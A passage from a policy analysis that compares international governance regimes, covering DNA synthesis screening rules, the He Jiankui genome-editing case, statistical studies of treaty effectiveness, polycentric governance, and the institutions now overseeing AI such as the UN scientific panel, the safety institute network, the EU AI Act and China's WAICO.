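Partial screening is still worth having because it hinders people with little time or skill and can alert the police. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, set a goal that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is harder to meet than it may appear because it counts companies rather than their share of sales, and most of the companies outside the consortium are probably small. Monrad and colleagues also want 90 percent of suppliers to pass realistic tests, and honest researchers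 to be able to buy DNA as cheaply and easily as before.

### From guidance to rules

The United States issued the first national guidance for suppliers in 2010 and expanded it in 2023 to cover buyers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory. Britain published its own guidance in 2024. Both are voluntary, and Berman found no other country with guidance of this kind.

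The US government then began to use its research funding to promote screening. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. Berman cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025, and the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after his deadline.

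The 2024 framework largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, will test screening systems, and only certified suppliers will qualify, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved system has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

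Privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside the policy, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Some large American DNA companies support a law for the whole market, which makes sense because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not.

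| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium procedure | 36 member companies | Voluntary |
| ISO standard | Producers that choose to adopt it | Voluntary |
| British guidance | Suppliers and users in Britain | Voluntary |
| American funding policy | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| EU Biotech Act | Anyone selling listed DNA or synthesisers in the EU | Proposed in December 2025 |
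| New Zealand gene technology bill | Suppliers, machine makers and distributors | Proposed, with criminal penalties |

The EU proposal would reach furthest, because it would apply to foreign companies that sell to European customers. Sellers would have to confirm who the customer is and why they need the product, and to refuse and report suspicious orders. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported that ministers agreed in June on their position on an accompanying directive, but the screening rules are in a separate regulation.

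### Genome editing and professional norms

Heritable human genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, shows what can happen when a field relies mainly on its members' restraint. At an international summit in 2015, leading scientists agreed that using the technique to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until they had settled the safety questions and there was broad public agreement. China's guidelines against doing so carried no serious penalty.

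In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world quickly condemned him, which suggests that the norm against such editing was widely shared. Yet several American researchers had known about his plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none warned publicly about what he intended to do.

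In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval documents. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of the announcement and published a framework for governing the technology in 2021. It recommended national oversight, a public register of research, and ways for people to report illegal or unsafe work, which might have helped in He's case, but it cannot enforce any of this. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced that they would research embryo editing, so the norm may now come under more pressure from commercial interest than it did from one ambitious scientist.

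### Treaty duties, national laws or buyers' conditions

DNA screening now has the same weakness that genome editing had in 2018. Most professionals follow the norm, but few laws bind those who don't. Berman argues that governments already have a legal duty to act, because Article IV of the convention requires every necessary measure to keep biological weapons out of private hands, and those measures should include screening now that DNA is easy to order. Security Council Resolution 1540 supports this reading because it requires all UN members to control biological materials. The 2027 review conference could confirm this reading without a new treaty.

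This is a good legal argument, and a clear statement would give reformers something to cite in their own countries. But the statement would need consensus, and the working group's draft only recommended that members develop "guidelines and regulations" on risks from new technologies. According to a 2021 index that Berman uses, more than a hundred countries have no biosecurity framework. Many governments already neglect the duties they have accepted, and without verification they would lose little by neglecting another.

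National laws could do more, because they can bind every supplier in a country, allow inspections, and give companies a legal basis for asking customers awkward questions. But a country that acts alone may lose business to its neighbours. California's governor gave a similar reason when he vetoed a state screening bill, questioning whether a patchwork of rules suited an international problem. Matching laws across countries would reduce the fear of losing business. Berman suggests that willing governments, companies and civil society groups could write common rules, much as the Basel Committee does for banks, but no such body exists yet, and countries without a DNA industry would have little reason to join one.

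Conditions set by buyers and funders avoid much of this difficulty because they reward companies for screening, wherever the companies are based. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American market rules could spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. The ozone treaty's trade rules and the grey list in finance give this some support, since both led reluctant governments to act by making refusal expensive. Hopkins also warns that industry could gain too much influence over the rules.

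For now, these conditions are the most promising option, because they give companies more to gain by screening and do not need agreement from nearly two hundred governments. The EU's version would be stronger than the American one, since it would cover private customers as well as publicly funded ones. But neither gives suppliers a reason to screen if they sell only within a country that has no screening rules. Getting those suppliers to screen would take a law in their own country, along with free software and training for any that are willing to screen but cannot afford to.

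## Conditions for success and failure across the cases

Six cases can suggest why some arrangements work, but they are few and mostly famous. Two groups of researchers have looked at many arrangements at once, one by pooling statistical studies of treaties and the other by reviewing research on polycentric governance. Neither result supports the view that one of these forms is generally the answer.

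### Pooling the evidence on treaties

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, published the first attempt to combine all the statistical research on whether treaties work. The project took ten years, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

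The studies measured different things, from child labour to carbon emissions. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A value above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. The team combined these values for each field and tested whether features of a treaty were associated with better results.

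Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that two of the largest improvements, less child labour and easier migration, were associated with joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

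The team also compared four ways of holding members to their promises: sharing information (transparency), monitoring by a treaty body (oversight), procedures for hearing complaints, and enforcement through specific sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. In other areas, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results.

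Treaties also tended to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. Those negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

Oddly, studies that looked for an effect when countries signed a treaty found the largest effects, while studies of ratification found much smaller ones and studies of the treaty's entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes that treaties change behaviour mainly through the attention and social pressure that surround negotiations. But governments may often commit to what they already plan to do, in which case the early improvement would have happened anyway.

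### How far to trust the result

The finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers:

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of 33 treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Any other difference between those two and the rest could explain why they did better. One of them may be the Kyoto Protocol, which was in the sample and had a penalty on paper. Its members briefly suspended Greece from carbon trading in 2008 for lacking a proper system to track emissions, Insurance Journal (2015) reported, but they could do nothing to Canada, which left the treaty. Counting enforcement clauses doesn't show whether members can escape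 the penalties.

The Z-statistic has a serious drawback because it measures how certain an effect is, not how large. Suppose one treaty cuts a pollutant by 1 percent with a standard error of 0.25, which gives a Z-statistic of 4. Another cuts a pollutant by 30 percent, but poor data leave a standard error of 20, so its Z-statistic is only 1.5. The first treaty looks far more successful, although the second probably did much more good. Trade researchers often have yearly records for thousands of pairs of countries, which gives their field an advantage when results are compared by Z-statistic.

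In the team's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) proposed a different measure, dividing each effect by the normal variation in the outcome, which does give some idea of size. They also stated that they would pool a broad range of countries, treaties and outcomes and then examine how much the results varied. Pooling is defensible for judging whether treaties in general deliver what they promise. It is less useful to a government considering one treaty, because an average of results on torture and air pollution does not describe the results for either.

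The sample is also a small and unusual share of environmental treaties. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* draws on a database of 2,280 environmental treaties, and the pooled analysis covered five. To evaluate a treaty statistically, researchers usually need years of comparable data and some countries that stayed out. Every country has joined the ozone treaty, which makes it hard to study this way. Down To Earth names Kyoto and a protocol on nitrogen oxides among the less successful environmental treaties, but neither it nor the team's own summaries mention the ozone treaty. If the pooled analysis included the ozone treaty, the best-known success in the field, it was only one of the five.

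Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because researchers have not studied them well enough. The claim in their summary's title that most treaties "do not work" is therefore too strong.

Researchers still disagree about whether human rights treaties work. In *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018), Chilton and Posner argue that the positive findings in newer studies may reflect a long-term improvement in human rights rather than an effect of the treaties. But *The Future of Human Rights Scholarship* (2018) describes work by Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, who found that women's rights improved when governments had to report on them to a UN committee. If they are right, oversight can help even without a penalty.

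The sample of treaties that researchers can evaluate leaves out failed negotiations. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that governments met in Geneva for twelve days in August 2025 and could not agree on even the basics of a treaty on plastic pollution, the second such failure. A treaty that nobody signs has no effects to measure, so the success rate of attempts to make treaties must be lower than the success rate of treaties. The missing cases could also make treaties look less effective than they can be, because ambitious drafts are probably more likely to collapse, as the inspection protocol for biological weapons did, and researchers are left with weaker treaties to evaluate.

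Hoffman urged governments that wanted a plastics treaty to matter to put enforcement into it, but demanding penalties may make agreement harder. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a study of more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950, offers some reassurance. It finds that monitoring and enforcement clauses had no significant effect on how many countries joined, while promises of assistance increased membership substantially. That fits what happened with China and India under the ozone treaty. However, the study covers only treaties that governments concluded, so it too leaves out negotiations that failed.

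### The tobacco convention

One treaty evaluation shows how difficult such measurements are. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, commits its 181 members to policies such as higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. National studies show that these policies reduce smoking when governments carry them out. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) asked whether the treaty itself had reduced smoking.

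The researchers collected cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 percent of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not show that the treaty had caused it. Almost every country had joined the treaty, so there was also no good comparison group. The researchers therefore estimated in two ways what would have happened without the treaty. The first extended the trend from before 2003 and looked for a break. The second used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict how much its people would smoke, assuming that the relationships between these factors and smoking stayed the same.

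Neither method found that the global decline had sped up, whether counting began with the start of negotiations in 1999 or the year each country became legally bound. But the second method was so imprecise that it could have missed a worldwide reduction of almost one cigarette a day per adult. In 2008, actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, and the gap would have had to reach 364 to be statistically significant.

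By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that tobacco companies moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, just as factories can move to countries with weaker climate policies. Rising incomes in Asia may also have made cigarettes easier to afford. The trend clearly improved only in Europe, and the researchers point to a possible explanation: the European Union required countries that wanted to join to adopt strict tobacco laws. If that explanation is correct, the offer of a valuable membership did more to reduce smoking there than the treaty did.

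Supporters of the convention can point to benefits that consumption figures would not show, at least in the first decade. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how important the treaty was when Uruguay had to defend its tobacco rules before a tribunal. A small country facing a large company gains from being able to say that its law carries out an international obligation.

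### The record of polycentric governance

Research on polycentric governance has produced fewer numbers and similarly mixed results. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) found 179 empirical articles from 2006 to 2020 and looked closely at the 112 that tested or tried to advance the idea. McGinnis and Kellner co-wrote the review, so its criticisms come from people who take the idea seriously.

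About half of the 112 articles assessed performance. Many case studies found that dividing authority helped people manage forests, water or fisheries, but usually only if the bodies involved had good ways to share information and coordinate. Others found that it failed or shifted burdens onto someone else. In poorer countries, reforms meant to create more decision-making centres sometimes weakened the local communities that had managed a resource before.

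Nearly a dozen studies found that polycentric arrangements encouraged experiments and learning. At least a dozen found high costs of coordination, at least eight found weak accountability, and at least seven found that marginalised groups risked exclusion. As Baldwin and colleagues admit, these counts are weak evidence of how common each effect is, because researchers choose cases that interest them and report the features they were looking for. Baldwin and colleagues had hoped to compare the cases systematically but gave up because many articles did not make clear what the researchers were trying to explain or what they thought explained it.

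Most of the studies covered two years or less, which is too short to see whether the various centres learn from one another and adapt. The few longer studies suggest that adaptation depends on who can change the rules. Lobster fishers in Maine could revise their rules in light of results, while in Nova Scotia such feedback was weaker and the system declined.

One Swedish-led study in the review found that polycentric governance worked well when policies at different levels, such as national and local, were inconsistent, and less well when a problem crossed jurisdictions at the same level. The second finding is particularly relevant to relations between countries, since they are jurisdictions at the same level.

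### HIV in the Eastern Cape

South Africa had more people living with HIV than any other country, and by the 2000s many organisations were trying to help. *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa* (Lieberman, 2011) examined the Eastern Cape, a poor province where many of them worked on the same health projects in the same places.

The constitution divides responsibility among national, provincial and local government. *Reconciling the science and policy divide* explains that the national government develops health policy, but provincial health departments receive the money and adapt the policy to their own needs. Foreign donors and civil society groups added programmes with their own priorities.

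Baldwin and colleagues cite Lieberman's study as evidence that such an arrangement can spread responsibility so thinly that it encourages free riding. For example, if a district needs more testing, the province can hope that a donor will pay for it, the donor can assume that the province has a plan, and the municipality can wait for both. Each can take credit if testing improves and blame the others if it doesn't.

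Voters were poorly placed to sort this out, because people who hold the wrong body responsible cannot put much pressure on the right one. *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, a shorter article by Lieberman, reports that South Africans overwhelmingly saw HIV as the national government's job, although the provinces led on health. In a 2009 survey, fewer than 20 percent of Eastern Cape residents named donors or civil society as appropriate authorities, though both played a large part.

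But this was an exploratory study of a single province, and the Eastern Cape had also inherited the weak administrations of two apartheid-era homelands. Provinces under the same constitution also performed very differently. *Reconciling the science and policy divide* gives vacancy rates for health professional posts of 29 percent in the Western Cape and 58.5 percent in Limpopo. The number of authorities was similar in both, so it cannot explain the difference.

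A single authority would not have been safer either. President Thabo Mbeki, in office from 1999 to 2008, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed treatment. The Western Cape and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières provided treatment anyway, and in 2002 campaigners won a Constitutional Court ruling that ordered the government to provide a drug that protects newborns from infection. Dividing authority saved lives in this case, but it worked best where a province was competent enough to act alone and a court could overrule the government. Courts with that power are mostly missing at the international level.

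### The six fields compared

The pooled studies cover many arrangements but say little about how any of them worked. The six cases have the opposite strengths.

| Field | Kind of problem | Key actors | Visibility of violations | Cost to outsiders | Speed of revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Aggregate effort | Four large users, few producers | Good where monitoring stations exist | High, through trade bans | Fast for listed chemicals | Near-complete phase-out |
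| Climate | Aggregate effort | Almost every country and industry | Emissions fairly visible | Very low | Slow, by consensus | Slower growth, no clear fall |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly weakest link | Dozens of suppliers, few would-be builders | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | High but uneven | Slow for the treaty, faster for export lists | Nine armed states |
| Internet | Mostly coordination | Thousands of networks, one root zone | High for basic connections | High, through loss of connection | Fast for additions, slow for replacements | Near-universal core, partial security |
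| Finance | Unequal costs and weak links | A few large financial centres | High for laws, low for laundering | Low for bank capital, higher for grey-listing | Fast to write, slow to apply | Safer banks, unclear effect on crime |
| Biotechnology | Weakest link | 36 screening companies, unknown others | Very low | Very low | Slow for the treaty | Few known weapons programmes, patchy screening |

The kind of problem does not determine the result by itself. Ozone and climate are both aggregate-effort problems, and Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, pairs their treaties because protecting the ozone layer and cutting greenhouse gases are similar goods with drastically different outcomes. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that the US Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously and later rejected Kyoto's terms without a dissenting vote. The difference lay in what each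 treaty seemed to offer the United States.

### Conditions that recur

Several conditions appear repeatedly in the more successful arrangements:

- At least one powerful government expected to gain from the rule even after paying its share.
- Countries or companies that stayed out, or broke the rule, lost something they valued.
- A small number of suppliers, banks or network operators controlled something that others needed.
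- Someone other than the party itself could detect a violation.
- Members that were willing to comply but could not afford to received money or technical help.
- Members could update the detailed rules without ratifying a new treaty.

The first two conditions seem to matter most. Every arrangement that got reluctant countries to make costly changes had a powerful sponsor, usually the United States, and some kind of penalty or reward. The third makes penalties practical, which is why a trade ban suited CFCs better than fossil fuels.

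An earlier framework by Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen overlaps with this list. They thought that treaties with social aims needed incentives that suit the participants, institutions that promote compliance, and interest groups strong enough to demand action. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* applied these ideas to a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Most interviewees in four rich countries said the code had not significantly changed policy, both eleven months and four years after its adoption. Rich countries benefit from hiring foreign doctors and nurses, and the code gave them no reason to stop. Interest groups are worth adding to the list, since American chemical companies helped the ozone treaty and American banks delayed the latest capital rules.

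The cases also help explain the finding about small negotiating forums. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Basel Committee both began with few members, who could agree on a demanding rule before other countries came under pressure to accept it.

### Where the pattern breaks

China shut down illegal CFC-11 production after it was exposed, although the members of the Montreal Protocol imposed no penalty. Exposure seems to have been enough, which suggests that oversight can achieve something without enforcement. Exposure probably worked because the government had little to gain from protecting small foam makers. North Korea had far more at stake, and exposure did not stop its nuclear weapons program.

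Bank capital rose after 2008 even though countries faced no formal penalty for ignoring the Basel standard. Of the six cases, this comes closest to a voluntary network getting its members to make a large sacrifice, although governments that had just bailed out banks wanted stricter rules anyway.

Most countries ratified the Kigali Amendment years before its trade ban could affect them. They may have expected the ban to matter eventually, or wanted to keep up with a market that was already changing. Available substitutes and the promise of aid probably also helped.

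IPv6 has been adopted too slowly, even though it belongs to the field where voluntary coordination should be easiest. A coordination problem is easy to govern only when people are choosing a first standard or somebody can set a date for replacing an old one.

Biological weapons are the hardest case to interpret. The convention meets almost none of the conditions on the list, yet known weapons programmes are few. Shared disgust at such weapons may explain this better than the treaty does. But there may also be programmes that nobody has discovered, which would make the record look better than it is.

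### Why six cases cannot prove causes

The six conditions can each be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, but there are only six fields to compare. Even if every field fitted the pattern, many other explanations would fit too. The conditions also tend to occur together. An industry with few producers is easier to monitor, easier to penalise and cheaper to compensate, so comparing fields cannot show which of these affected the outcome.

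The fields do not provide independent evidence either. The United States was central to all of them, so it is hard to say whether a design would work without American support, and officials copied earlier designs. Governments may also put penalties into a treaty only when they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties a sign of agreement rather than its cause.

The choice of cases is another problem, because all six fields have institutions that lasted long enough to be studied. Plastic pollution would make a useful seventh row, since it has many producers, strong opposition from some governments and no treaty so far. Adding more such failures might show that some of the conditions are also common in failed attempts.

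Evidence from within a case is more convincing than comparisons between cases, because fewer other things differ. South Korea joined the ozone treaty, and countries that depended on foreign banks responded quickly to grey-listing, apparently because they feared losing business. Both examples support the second condition, a loss from staying out or breaking the rule, fairly well. There is much less evidence of this kind for the speed of revision, since members find it easiest to change rules quickly when they already agree on what to do.

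## The international bodies that now deal with AI

More than a hundred international institutions now deal with artificial intelligence, and none has authority over the others. Some assess the science, write standards or test models, and a few make rules, but hardly any can force a company to act against its wishes. This matters most for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, because a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models and offer them worldwide.

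| Task | Main bodies in late 2026 | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report | None |
| Political discussion | UN Global Dialogue, AI summits | None |
| Standards and reporting | OECD, ISO, European standards bodies | None, unless a law or a customer demands compliance |
| Testing models | National AI institutes and their network | Mostly depends on companies' consent |
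| Making binding rules | European Union, national governments, Council of Europe | Strong in the EU, uneven elsewhere |
| Enforcing them | European Commission, national regulators | Fines and loss of a market |
| Spreading access to AI | World AI Cooperation Organization, UN agencies | None |

### Two assessments of the science

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its forty experts summarise existing research on the risks, benefits and effects of AI but do no new research. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, gathered in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July.

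The UN's AI panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) but has to work much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, while the AI panel must report every year. The AI panel can also publish short briefs between reports, which get less scientific scrutiny. Having less time for review is probably worth it, because a report on AI that took six years would be useless.

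Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted some say in its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who describes this dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations article, took part in it as an AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The two sides could not agree on the panel's working methods and passed a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest and report approval.

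Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its forty experts work mainly for large American ones. This raises a fair concern about independence, because the companies also pay for much of the research that the panel has to judge. The concern holds even though the four are a small share of the panel and people who have worked on frontier models know things that outsiders don't.

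Too much independence from governments is also a risk. IPCC member governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slow and political but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI panel has no similar way to commit governments to its findings. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so it has little reason to feel bound by their conclusions.

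The UN panel also competes with the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit in 2023. The report is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers benefits and social effects. Two assessments that agreed would be more persuasive than one, but less so than if they were independent, because they draw on much the same research and many of the same specialists.

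### The UN dialogue and the summits

The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel must present its findings. The meeting is meant for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Like the Internet Governance Forum, the meeting makes no binding decisions.

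The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the statements that governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Turkey's. Many governments called for some coordination of rules but offered few ideas about where to deal with threats to peace and security. Access to the technology was the most common theme and looked most likely to produce commitments.

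The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that admitting every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They have a harder job than their predecessors because, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a UN review of digital policy that September. A list of shared priorities would not bind anyone, but failure to agree even on that would suggest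 that the prospects for a treaty are poor.

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and most leading developers have since done so. The AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 dealt more with investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The series has no permanent secretariat, so each host largely chooses the subject, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

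### Standards and voluntary reports

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The G20, which includes China and Russia, then endorsed principles drawn from them. In 2023 the G7, through its Hiroshima Process, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply it. The OECD responded in February 2025 with a questionnaire on how a company identifies risks, protects its models from theft and handles incidents. Companies choose whether to answer, and the OECD publishes their answers without verifying them.

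About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese developer did. The reports let outsiders compare what companies say they do. But the FATF evaluations of money-laundering laws showed that it is much easier to produce paperwork than to change behaviour, and FATF sends its own inspectors, which this process does not.

Technical bodies write more detailed standards. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published one on how organisations should manage their AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it, but it covers procedures and does not limit a model's capabilities. European standards bodies are writing others to support the EU's AI law. Companies that follow these will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law, which gives them a strong reason to influence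 the drafting. The work fell behind schedule, which is partly why the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the law's obligations.

Standards for how AI systems exchange data are a coordination problem, and voluntary bodies should manage them well. Safety standards are different because a careful developer pays for extra testing while much of the benefit goes to others.

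### Government institutes that test models

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023, staffed largely by technical experts who could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In November 2024, institutes and government offices formed an international network with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network resembles the regulators' networks Slaughter described, but most of its members are not regulators and cannot order a company to change or withhold a model.

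The network's most useful work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. This matters for any future rule that depends on a test score. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

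Both founding institutes have since changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the joint testing fairly well, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, to stay in. But it also narrows the network's purpose. Members agree to improve how they measure risks, and leave each government to decide what to do about them.

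China is not a member, so the network has no access to the Chinese developers of many of the best models that anyone can download, and can only test those models after release. Early access to American models depends mostly on agreements with the companies.

### Europe's law and Europe's treaty

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and in some cases to foreign systems whose output people use there. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

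The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This works like the capital rules that foreign banks faced in New York and London, because a company must accept the rule to keep its access to a valuable market. A developer may also find it simpler to run the same risk checks on every model than to keep a separate European version, which would benefit people outside Europe too. But a company can also choose to keep its products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new type of model there because of regulatory uncertainty, and in 2025 it refused to sign the code of practice that most of its main American rivals accepted as a way to comply with the Act. The threat of exclusion also weakens if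 Europe's share of the market shrinks or if its governments start to fear falling behind.

China's rules similarly cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, including those from abroad. Each system protects people in its own market but has little effect on companies that sell only elsewhere.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty promise that their use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More than fifty countries have backed it, including the EU's 27 members, for which the EU signed. The United States signed under President Biden.

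Ratification counts for more than signature, and the AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The ozone treaty needed ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Five European countries without a frontier developer could therefore bring the AI convention into force, and nothing would change for the companies that build the leading models. The convention's rules are also weak for those companies. Governments must apply it to public bodies and firms acting for them, but may choose how to address the risks from other private firms. The convention excludes national defence, exempts national security activities, and sets no penalty for countries that break it.

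### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord's title overstates its content, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

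In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, though the gap may simply give the auditors time to prepare.

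The accord is a national arrangement, but it could do more for people in other countries than most of the international ones, because it covers several of the world's leading developers. But it depends on companies' willingness and the president's interest. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that falls short breaks no law. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

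### China's organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to start the organisation's operations.

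WAICO, the AI cooperation body unveiled by China, will have a council of members to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for the body: training and technology for poorer countries, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and support for the UN. None of these involves testing models or restricting developers. They resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful technology, but without the inspections that accompanied it.

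WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) noted. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General still attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative China announced in 2023.

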